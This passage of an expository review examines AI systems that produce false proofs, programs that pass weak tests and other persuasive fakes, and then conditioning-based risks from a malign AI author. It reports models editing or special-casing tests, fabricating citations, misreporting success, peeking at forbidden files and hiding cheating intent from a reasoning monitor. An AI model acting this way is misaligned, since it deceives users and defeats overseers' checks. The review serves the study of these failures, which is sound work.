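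| Model | False proofs, all 504 statements | False proofs where it had solved the original | False proofs where it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0% | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7% | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.5% | 33.3% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4 | 43.4% | 41.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1% | 55.6% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 70.9% |

All ten models gave false proofs more often when they had failed to solve the original problem. The average difference was about 17 percentage points, though it was under one point for GPT-OSS-120B and under five for Grok 4. A small model graded the original proofs and will have misgraded some of them, which probably makes the differences look smaller than they are.

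Inability is therefore only part of the explanation. When Petrov and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before trying to prove it, its rate of false proofs fell by 34 points, so it could apparently avoid about half of them once it had a reason to look. Most of the improvement came from responses that proved the original theorem without mentioning that the question was wrong. Rates rose by up to 15.6 points when the conversation made it look as if the model had proposed the false theorem itself.

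Other remedies helped less. Qwen3-235B's rate fell by 8.6 points when it wrote four answers and chose the best one itself, but it often chose a false proof even when the four included an honest answer. Asking for a numerical confidence score barely helped. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen3-4B on 13,000 examples, mostly of the desired behavior, lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%.

A tendency to answer the question as posed would explain these results, and training that rewards guessing could produce it. But the study didn't compare the models with earlier versions from before reinforcement learning, so it can't show where the tendency came from. All ten models date from 2025, and the problems are at undergraduate level or below.

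### Wrong proofs of research problems

The First Proof project tests newer systems on harder material. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but not published, so the organisers know that a proof exists and that the systems can't have read it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of four systems on ten problems in late May and early June 2026, which produced 39 solutions. Two or three expert referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it.

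Seventeen solutions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were beyond easy repair. Four of the 22 failed solutions contained a clear admission that they were incomplete, and two more contained a partial one. Some of these admissions may not have come from a model, because the software around one system had inserted disclaimers after a technical fault.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which ran without any extra software, passed five problems and failed five. The referees' summaries don't mention it admitting failure on any of the five it failed, but its prompt told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which gave it little opportunity to do so.

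The wrong proofs covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest step only briefly, often with a claim that it was standard or a citation to a paper that didn't contain the result. On a problem from the mathematician Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited one of his earlier papers for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem. On another problem, it used a result that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere, a mistake the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble finding.

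Whether the invented theorem counts as honest error depends on the kind of author the reader infers. The same page could come from someone who misremembers Guth's paper, which would be a mistake, or from someone who makes up a reference to finish a proof, which would be deception.

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organisers introduced negative scores so that a wrong answer would score worse than no answer. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system, ProofCouncil, answered nine of ten problems correctly, and GPT-6 Astra on its own answered seven. Every solution from the only system with an open-weight model, Kimi K3, had major errors. Only Anthropic's system, Siege, declined any problems. It submitted five answers, three of them correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). So the penalty on the test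 was not enough to make most systems withhold answers. Kalai and colleagues' argument is about the scoring used in training, which this penalty didn't change.

A simple calculation shows why harder problems should bring more false proofs. Suppose a system finds a correct proof with probability s and, when it fails, declines to answer with probability d. The share of its submitted proofs that are wrong is

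(1 − s)(1 − d) / [s + (1 − s)(1 − d)].

| Chance of a correct proof | Wrong share if it never declines | Wrong share if it declines after 9 in 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 90% | 47% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% |

Even if a system admits 90% of its failures, most of the proofs it gives will be wrong once problems are hard enough. To stay equally reliable, it would have to admit a larger share of its failures as problems got harder. The models tested in BrokenMath tended to do the opposite, accepting false statements more often when they had failed to solve the original problem.

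Proofs for harder problems are also harder to judge. *Nemotron*, a model trained for olympiad mathematics, got full marks on four of the six problems at the 2026 IMO. Official graders gave its proofs for problems 3 and 6 one point out of seven each. Both proofs had passed the system's own final panel, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that they also received credit in two further evaluations by models.

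Several verifiers may provide less protection than their number suggests. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly announced that it had solved a problem and that a known bound could be improved. The log lists three verifiers as rejecting the proof. Two had found fault with the mathematics, but the third had crashed, and the software recorded the crash as a rejection, as it would have done even if the proof had been correct.

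### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker works differently from these judges. In Lean, a widely used language for formal proofs, a small program called the kernel checks each proof. It doesn't accept "by standard arguments" in place of a step, and a made-up citation doesn't help unless the cited theorem also has a formal proof. An honest author's mistake almost always leaves a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel rejects it. A mistake could pass if it happened to coincide with a fault in the kernel, but an honest author, unlike a cheat, isn't looking for such faults.

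Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, apply this condition to 68 of Erdős's problems that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove a fixed Lean statement, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra settled 3% and four other AIs settled none. Those rates apply only to that budget. Because Lean checks each proof, a flawed one counts as a failure without an expert having to spend days finding the hole in a convincing paper.

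The most common remaining error is in the statement. The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean evaluates 0 − 1 as 0 when working with them. A conjecture containing "n − 1" may then be false at n = 0 only because of this convention, and a system can give a valid one-line disproof of the formal statement without resolving the intended conjecture.

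This happens often when a model writes the statement as well as the proof. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI published with its papers in October 2026, about 38 (13%) did not state the theorem that the paper claimed. Those theorems may still be true, but the files don't prove them. The earlier P versus NP calculation assumed that an honest error passes a checker once in a trillion times, which is reasonable only if someone has confirmed that the statement is right.

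Left to Solve, a website that invites people to point AI agents at any of 45,232 open problems, has the same difficulty on a larger scale. News coverage on 1 December 2026 repeated its figure of 2,616 solved problems. Number 10's *Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns* (2026) notes that thousands of the accepted proofs still need human review, and that reviewers have already found that many answer the wrong question. The blog's author, a long-standing critic of formal verification, argued almost fifty years ago that proof is a social process, as he recalls in *AI Proof Automation* (2026).

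A statement is usually much shorter than its proof. The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which nobody has read in full, but a mathematician needs to read only the final statement and the definitions behind it to know what it proves. Six checkers have accepted the proof, which guards against a fault in any one of them. However, they all take the statement as given, so none of them would detect that it misstates the hypothesis.

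Many requests have no formal statement. Jermyn's textbook from the year 4000 contains proofs that its methods produce aligned AI, but a checker could verify them only against a formal definition of "aligned". If the definition left out something important, the proofs could be flawless and the AI still dangerous. Similarly, a proof about the equations behind a fusion plant design doesn't show that they describe the plasma. For an argument about policy or the interpretation of an experiment, there may be nothing to formalise, so someone has to read it and look for mistakes. Even in mathematics this takes a lot of expert time. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid of First Proof counted "how hard it is to check these solutions" among the main findings of the second batch.

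## Outputs that satisfy the judge and not the task

Expert checking is expensive, so people often rely on cheaper judges, such as a small test suite, a learned scoring model or a hurried reader. Every such judge accepts some outputs that lack the quality it is meant to detect. A persuasive fake is one of these outputs that reached the user because it passes the check. Either a selection step kept it for passing, or training made the model produce more outputs that pass.

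A persuasive fake can arise without anyone intending to deceive. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined programs that turn brain scans into pictures of what the person was looking at. One published study had generated five pictures per scan and shown the one most similar to the original. Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the scan data until it held no information about the original picture, then followed the same procedure. The best of the five still looked convincing, because the generator makes realistic pictures from any data and choosing the closest of five made the result resemble the original.

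### The arithmetic of false passes

Suppose a share p of a model's samples is genuine and the judge always accepts those. It also accepts a share f of the other samples, which is its false-pass rate. Then genuine outputs make up

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

of everything that passes. This is Bayes' rule again, with all the rival explanations lumped together. For a judge with f = 0.001, it gives:

| Share of samples that are genuine | Average draws until one passes | Share of passes that are genuine |
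|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999 | 0.1% |

Genuine and false passes are equally common when p is about equal to f. In the last row, the user gets a pass after about a thousand draws, but a genuine output takes a million on average. Drawing more samples produces more passes but doesn't make each pass more likely to be genuine. A million draws would give about 1,000 passes, of which about one would be genuine.

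A small trial may not reveal the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates the chance of getting a correct answer within N draws by multiplying the chance that at least one draw passes the judge by the share of passes that are correct. In the middle row, ten draws yield a correct answer about 1% of the time, the same as with a perfect judge. Ten thousand draws would almost certainly yield one with a perfect judge, but do so only half the time with this judge.

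For a single problem, the number of failed attempts before a pass doesn't affect how likely the pass is to be genuine. When problems vary in difficulty, a late pass is less trustworthy than an early one. Suppose a model solves half of its problems once in every two attempts on average and the other half once in 10,000, and f is still 0.001. A pass on the first attempt is genuine 99.7% of the time, but a pass after 20 failures is genuine only 9% of the time, because an easy problem rarely takes that many attempts.

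### Resampling against weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs pass the judge without being correct, using two collections of short programming exercises. Each collection has an original set of tests and a much larger extended set. They used the original tests as the judge and the extended tests to find out which programs were correct. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

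The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. Some models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false pass (a wrong program that passes) does four times as much harm as a correct program does good. Under that assumption, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When they made false passes harmful enough, the best number was zero.

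False passes became more common with more attempts, because the easy exercises were solved early. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for Code Llama, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. Exercises with poor tests caused much of the gap between models, so the sizes of these effects reflect the tests as much as the models. The models are now old, but the ceiling applies to any model whose judge sometimes gives false passes.

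*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic judge had accepted, and found more wrong answers on problems that had needed more attempts. Language models doing the same check underestimated how many were wrong. According to *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), when there are many candidate answers, a judge can reject some correct ones as long as those it accepts are reliable.

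### Training on human approval

Training a model against a judge raises f, the fraction of fakes that the judge accepts, whereas selecting from a fixed model's outputs leaves f unchanged. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is genuine, f is 0.001, and training makes every accepted output 100 times as probable relative to the rejected ones. Genuine outputs then rise to 8% of samples, but f rises to 9%, so half of the accepted outputs are still fakes. A developer who combined the new share of genuine outputs with the old value of f would think that 99% of the accepted outputs were genuine.

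Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested how training on human approval affects real evaluators. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One version's reward came from a model of human judgments on this task, and another's came from a model of general chatbot preferences. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

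Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
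| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were correct only slightly more often after training. On the questions, the trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test suite but fooled its evaluator, while the untrained model's program passed 58% and failed the evaluator's first test.

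Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the misleading answers came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so the figures don't apply to current systems or to experts with much more time.

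### Tests that no correct program can pass

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an answer that passed could be right or wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed this ambiguity by setting p to zero. It changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 where the specification implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, two tests expect different answers from the same call. The models were told to put the specification first, so Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

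They used 103 algorithm problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The instructions also made a large difference, as these results for the conflicting tasks show:

| Tasks | Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Follow the specification and don't edit the tests | over 85% | over 85% | – |
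| LiveCodeBench | Also stop and explain if a test is wrong, and don't tailor the code to it | 1% | 33% | – |
| SWE-bench | Loose | 66% | – | 55% |
| SWE-bench | Strict | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| SWE-bench | Strict, with a way to flag the task and quit | 9% | 12% | a much smaller drop |

Some models edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote special cases for the exact test inputs, created an object that would equal anything it was compared with, or kept track of calls so that the same call could return two different answers. Models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software.

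The benchmark has flaws. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) dropped 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones because their altered test files had faults such as failing to compile. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that a model may take an obviously inconsistent test for a mistake and openly repair it, which is hardly cheating.

Newer models still cheat on coding tasks, but at very different rates. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks in November 2026. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of them, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. All of the cheats were special cases on one-off tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna similar problems with a faulty test and instructions that forbade the cheat. Of the agents working alone, 7% still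 cheated. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its runs, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of passing runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, which confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed and 73% of those that Claude Fable 5 passed. Often the agent had found the reference solution in the project's version history. The rate then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The set-ups differed between models, so the comparisons are rough, but they show that more capable models don't always cheat more.

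GPT-6 Astra did much worse in one of Phan and colleagues' tests, which resembles the improbable requests discussed here. They asked agents to prove an open conjecture independently but left a link to an archive with a supposed proof. Depending on the model, agents tried to cheat in 52% to 98% of runs, for example by opening the archive. GPT-6 Astra tried to cheat in 90% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average rate across all ten kinds of task, 11%, but tried to cheat in 62% of runs on this one.

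### When to call it deception

Under the definition used so far, an output is deceptive if its author doesn't believe the content and chooses features to persuade. A judge passing an output that fails the task isn't enough to show either condition. To call the output deceptive, we would need evidence that the model had information that its output failed the task, added the misleading feature because of the judge, and kept this from the user.

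Ghosh's results are mixed. After each cheat, he asked the model for a final report, and all 55 reports disclosed the special case, so the models evidently had the information. Without being asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, but they mostly wrote no visible text at all.

Ghosh also tried adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions. A rule against special-casing the tests cut its cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to one, so Sonnet may have cheated because it misunderstood what the user wanted. But "This session is recorded.", which contains no information about what the user wanted, cut them to six. This result suggests that Sonnet's behavior depends partly on who might be watching, though the sentence may also just prompt more careful work.

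A run in CheatBench is harder to excuse. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for an assessment of its abilities. According to its reasoning summary, using a colleague's work would misrepresent those abilities and it shouldn't look, but its next action was to open the colleague's file.

In other misreports, the model shows no sign of knowing that its report is false. *Why do models task game*, a forum post, notes that the reasoning before a false report of success often contains only a line such as "Let me summarize what I've done," with no plan to deceive. Models that cheat more on tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as those about software that doesn't exist. The post treats this correlation as weak evidence of a general tendency to produce whatever sounds plausible.

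Luo and colleagues call a pass a violation only if the record shows a specific way of cheating, a knowing choice to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. If any of these is missing, they count the pass as unearned but don't conclude why it happened. Even with these rules, two of the researchers disagreed on the labels for 8 of 39 runs.

### Phantom evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, argue that generative AI destroys the link between looking convincing and being true. People are impressed by a polished result because so few of all possible outputs would look like that. But a generative model hardly ever produces the others. What matters is how often a convincing output appears when the thing it should show is absent. This is f again, with a human impression as the judge. A convincing output multiplies the odds that it is genuine by

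P(convincing | genuine) / f.

In Kamitani and Shirakawa's main example, an observer assumes that a model has a million equally likely outputs, only one of which would be convincing. In fact, the model produces a convincing output 2% of the time when there is no genuine result behind it. If genuine results look convincing 90% of the time, the observer thinks the output has multiplied the odds of a genuine result by 900,000, but the true factor is 45. If the researcher tried 20 analyses and reported the best, the true factor is 2.7. Kamitani and Shirakawa use the term "phantom evidence" for the difference between the observer's factor and the true one on a logarithmic scale.

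Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that the mathematics is just Bayes' rule. The claim that needs testing is that f, the probability that a wrong output is approved, has become so high that looking convincing is worthless as evidence. Approval multiplies the odds that an output is right by the probability that a right output is approved, divided by f, so the factor is at most 1/f. By Wen and colleagues' figures, training lowered this maximum from 2.4 to 1.5 and from 2.1 to 1.4 on the questions, and from 3.4 to 2.1 on the programs. They measured f on items that both versions of the model got wrong, which may be unusually hard. Kamitani and Shirakawa themselves cite a study in which reviewers took 32% of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for real ones, which allows a factor of up to 3.1.

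The link has become weak, but "destroys" is too strong a word. A factor of two is still useful when the odds are even, but it makes almost no difference when a solution had a one-in-a-million chance of being genuine. The argument is therefore most accurate for improbable requests.

Kamitani and Shirakawa's conclusion that the share of published findings that are true falls back to what it was before anyone made an observation holds only if fakes look convincing as often as genuine results do. Their claim that polishing an output can't add evidence is right for a picture made from a brain scan, because all the information about the target has to come through the scan. But a proof's validity can be determined from its text, so a more explicit version can give the reader more evidence by being easier to check. They accept that their argument is weaker where independent checks take little effort,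 and give proof checkers as an example.

Their most useful advice is to measure f by running the whole procedure, including any selection of the best result, on cases where no genuine output is possible. The shuffled brain scans, the contradictory tests in ImpossibleBench and the false theorems in BrokenMath are all such cases.

### Stronger judges

Most outputs that pass the judge are genuine only if f, the fraction of wrong outputs it accepts, is smaller than p, the fraction of samples that are genuine. If one sample in a million is genuine, the judge can accept no more than about one wrong output in a million. Several methods lower f, but none brings it to zero.

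More tests catch more bugs, but a program can still fail on inputs that no test covers. Hiding the tests from the model makes it harder to tailor code to them. In ImpossibleBench, this cut cheating to near zero but also reduced honest successes on the original tasks.

Language models have become much better reviewers. In 2025, Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86–89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One accepted "backward compatibility" as an excuse for code that contradicted the task. In 2026, Ghosh's reviewer caught all 55 natural cheats and 140 scripted ones, many of them disguised, while Vaid's approved one cheat in 172, which is still far more than one in a million. Catching 55 out of 55 shows only that the miss rate for such cheats is probably below about 5%. To show in the same way that the rate is below one in a million, a reviewer would have to catch about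 three million known cheats without a miss.

Asking the same judge repeatedly reduces only its random errors. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), averaging 16 evaluations instead of using one raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%, and the gains were levelling off. A majority vote can make results worse, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out. Suppose a judge accepts genuine outputs 90% of the time, and 1% of wrong outputs each fool it 60% of the time. With enough votes, it accepts nearly all the genuine outputs but also nearly all of those fakes. The share of wrong outputs it accepts therefore rises from 0.6% to nearly 1%, a larger proportional increase than for genuine outputs. If each fake fooled it only 40% of the time, voting would remove nearly all of them.

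A second judge helps more, as long as it makes different mistakes. If two judges each have an f of one in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong output in a million will get past both. If the second judge passes a tenth of the wrong outputs that the first passes, that rises to one in 10,000. Judges trained on similar data are likely to miss some of the same errors. A formal proof checker has a far lower f than any of these judges, but it checks only the statement it receives.

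Developers can also block each way of cheating as they find it. Luo and colleagues repaired one task to block the recorded cheat, but agents could still get the same hidden information another way. They therefore recommend running new agents on a repaired task and reviewing their passes too.

These error rates also apply only if nobody trains the model against the judge. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues with a monitor that detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating, but its written reasoning no longer revealed the intent.

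## The argument that extreme requests bring in a deceptive AI author

A model trained against a weak judge can learn to produce convincing fakes. A pure text predictor might also produce them if it infers that a deceiver wrote the text it is continuing. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about AI deceivers. They argue that a sufficiently improbable request makes such an author likely, even if the prompt never mentions AI.

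### From chess to research

The first example is an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990 the players were most likely exceptional human masters, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Suppose that computers played 1% of recorded games in both years, and that one human game in 1,000 met some high standard. If one computer game in 100,000 met it in 1990 and half of them did in 2022, the probability that a game of that standard came from a computer rose from 0.01% to 83%. If the standard were stricter, so that only one human game in a million but 40% of computer games met it in 2022, the probability for that year would be 99.98%.

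Hubinger and colleagues also had an early GPT-3.5 model write an article headed "The future of AI", and the model ended it with "This article was written by an AI writer." When they put the words "This article was written by" directly under the heading, the model completed the line with "[Sophia]" instead. Perhaps the finished article looked like an AI's work, or perhaps articles rarely end with such a line unless an AI wrote them. OpenAI's training on human feedback may also have inclined the model to call itself an AI. The researchers got different outputs when they tried again later.

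The argument goes on from there:

1. As AI systems improve, a very good piece of research becomes stronger evidence of an AI author.
2. Some advanced AIs might be malign, and one of them could publish a false solution to the alignment problem to manipulate its readers.
3. This sounds far-fetched, but so does a real solution within a year, and the model has to weigh one improbability against the other.
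4. A model asked for a solution may therefore write what it predicts a malign AI would write.

The model only needs to be able to infer that such an AI could exist. It doesn't need to have seen any text by one or to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries his best to do what a malign superintelligence would do. His advice would be dangerous even though he is only human.

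### The floor

Users might try to avoid this by describing a world in which nobody builds advanced AI. But the model may assign some probability to a malign superintelligence that already exists in secret and can fake whatever the prompt describes. No description of the future can rule this out, so Hubinger and colleagues conclude that a request can be only so improbable before it becomes unsafe.

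Let m be the probability, before any request, of a malign AI that would make the condition come true, and let h be the probability that the condition comes true without one. By the same weighing of explanations as before, the probability that the malign AI is behind the output is

m / (m + (1 − m)h).

The table uses an invented m of 1 in 10,000.

| Probability without the malign AI (h) | Total probability of the condition | Probability that the malign AI is behind it |
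|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 909 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.999% |

Hubinger and colleagues say that a condition is unsafe if it is less probable than the malign AI. Taken literally, no condition that the AI would be sure to bring about can meet that test, because such a condition is at least as probable as the AI, as the middle column shows. Someone who checked only that the total probability stayed above the floor of 1 in 10,000 would approve every row. The floor has to be compared with h, and the crossover comes where h is about equal to m.

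In an earlier forum post, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger (2022) correctly point out that if a condition has probability x in a world without a manipulative AI, imposing it multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1/x. They add that the acceptable risk depends on the alternative. If the odds of the AI are 1 to 10,000 and some other plan has a 20% chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4, the lowest acceptable x is 1 in 40,000. At that point the output has an 80% chance of coming from the AI, so even if every other output solved the problem, the request would do no better than the other plan.

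### What the floor assumes

Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the malign AI knows people in other worlds may be running predictions of its world, and wants to influence them. It might, for example, suspect that it is inside a prediction. They also assume that it can foresee which conditions those people will impose and meet them with near certainty. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the AI's existence, 1 in 10 to its having this motive and 1 in 10 to its meeting the condition, m is only 1 in 100,000. Hubinger and colleagues later wrote that the assumption of perfect faking was "clearly not fully true", and that the floor falls in proportion to the AI's chance of faking the condition.

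The AI would find exact wording especially hard to foresee. If each word of a recipe adds four bits of improbability, a 100-word recipe has a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, far below any plausible floor. But nobody should suspect a superintelligence of writing it, because a faker would also have had to choose the same details, as with the lottery ticket.

An AI also can't satisfy many mutually exclusive conditions at once, so Adam Jermyn, commenting on Lucassen and Hubinger's post, suggested choosing the condition at random. Suppose any of 1,000 weather patterns would nudge politics in a useful direction, each has a natural probability of one in a million, and m is 1 in 10,000. An AI that was sure to match the chosen pattern would be behind 99% of the outputs. An AI that had to guess would match it one time in 1,000 and be behind 9%. Guessing evenly is the best it can do. If it always guessed the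 same pattern, it would be behind only about 0.1% of outputs on average.

Lucassen replied that asking for any of the 1,000 patterns gives the same benefit without a random choice. The AI is then sure to meet the condition, but the natural probability rises to 1 in 1,000, and the AI is again behind 9% of cases. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that one should use the least specific condition that works. Lucassen wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on random choice, since his examples were very simple.

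Hubinger and colleagues note that a model asked for astonishingly good alignment research might instead infer a world in which the field is more advanced. If this interpretation has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 1 in 100 such worlds produces the research, it adds 1 in 100,000 to h, however unlikely the actual world is to produce the research. The malign AI is still behind 91% of outputs if m is 1 in 10,000, but at most 9% if m is 1 in a million. The possibility of a more advanced field therefore limits the malign AI's share of outputs, but the limit is low enough to help only if an advanced field is a more probable explanation than a malign AI.

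Honest AIs count towards h too. Nobody suspects a chess program of playing well in order to deceive, and the same may become true of mathematics if AIs come to prove major theorems such as the Riemann hypothesis. If honest AIs would produce a given result one time in 100, then h is at least about 1 in 100, and the first row of the table applies even if no human could have produced the result. For results of this kind, the weakest step in the argument is therefore from "an AI wrote this" to "a malign AI wrote this". That step is stronger for alignment research, where a malign AI would have a motive to offer a subtly flawed solution. Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking for the work of future AIs is circular, because it is safe only if those AIs are likely to be safe, in which case there was less need to ask.

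All these probabilities are the model's, which may differ from the user's. A user may think nuclear war is fairly likely while the model, which may have better information about international politics, gives it a probability near zero. A request that the user considers mild could then be below the floor.

### Remedies and their costs

Several modest requests can be much safer than one extreme one. Suppose a problem has two independent parts, each with a natural probability of 1 in 100 of being solved, and m is 1 in 1,000. A single request for both solutions has a natural probability of about 1 in 10,000, so it avoids the malign AI only 9% of the time. Two separate requests both avoid it 83% of the time. Splitting the problem helps only when the parts are hard. In one of Lucassen and Hubinger's examples, one step has a 90% chance of success, the other has a 10% chance, and m is 1%. About 90%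 of attempts avoid the AI whether the steps are requested together or separately.

The total risk also grows with the number of requests. Ten separate requests with a 9% risk each have a 61% chance of bringing in the malign AI at least once. The total would be lower if the model already had good evidence about whether such an AI exists, because the ten outputs would then tend to be all safe or all unsafe. But Lucassen and Hubinger point out that an AI could hide its traces from the internet to keep the model uncertain.

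The requests must also stay separate. Jermyn's *Conditioning generative models with restrictions* considers asking for alignment research from five years ahead, then telling the model that this research exists today and asking for another five years' worth. If five years of research would naturally appear overnight one time in a million, and m is 1 in 1,000, the malign AI writes 99.9% of the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues add that the model would eventually conclude, correctly, that a predictor like itself had written the research, but it might take that predictor to be misaligned. Jermyn still allows using an answer to write a better question. Even so, avoiding feedback is limiting, because many problems can't be solved in parallel. It would also rule out much of what AI agents now do, since they routinely build on their own earlier output.

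Another remedy is to describe a world with fewer AIs. The prompt could report a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive. Jermyn prefers milder conditions, such as a US ban on exporting chip designs, which might delay AI by a few years. Suppose that a piece of research takes ten years, that there is a 10% chance a malign AI appears in that time and writes the result, and that humans succeed 10% of the time if none appears. Suppose also that a disaster with a probability of 1% would cut the chance of a malign AI appearing to 0.1%. If the chance that a malign AI already exists and is faking such text is 1 in 100,000, reporting the disaster lowers the malign AI's share of the outputs from 53% to 2%. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the share falls only to 50%, because the disaster is itself an improbable condition that an existing malign AI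 would readily fake.

Training only on older text would lower the floor to the probability the model would have assigned at an earlier date, but developers would lose a lot of data. They could instead use all the data and prompt the model with an imaginary past, but the training data would contradict this past, so the model might treat the prompt as fiction or manipulation.

The user can also try to make the AIs in the predicted world safer instead of rarer, for example by reporting that all the major laboratories have adopted a certain safe method. This requires the user to know of such a method. If the model assigns almost no chance to the method working, reports of success will only make mistakes or manipulation more likely.

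The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Hubinger and colleagues suggest listing conditions from likely to unlikely, testing the quality of the outputs at each step, and stopping when they no longer improve. If a model's outputs are already at their best under a condition with a natural probability of 1 in 100, moving to a condition with a probability of one in a million gains nothing and, in the table above, raises the malign AI's share from 1% to 99%. The Decision Transformer suits this method because the user can request an exact level of reward, although a careless user can just as easily request far too much.

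This procedure depends on a judge who can tell when outputs have stopped improving. If the model switched from human research to a skilful fake, the outputs might appear to get better, and the tester would continue down the list. The remedy also limits what one can ask for because, according to Hubinger and colleagues, conditioning can't safely produce anything beyond what some conceivable group of humans could do. They hoped this would be enough, since it might include several years' work by highly capable people in perfect conditions.

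### Do models infer an AI author from quality?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a direct test of the chess example. Researchers would show a model expert and amateur attempts at a task, ask it whether a human or an AI produced each one, and compare its answers with whether humans or AIs are better at the task. The closest recent experiments mostly ask models to choose between AI authors.

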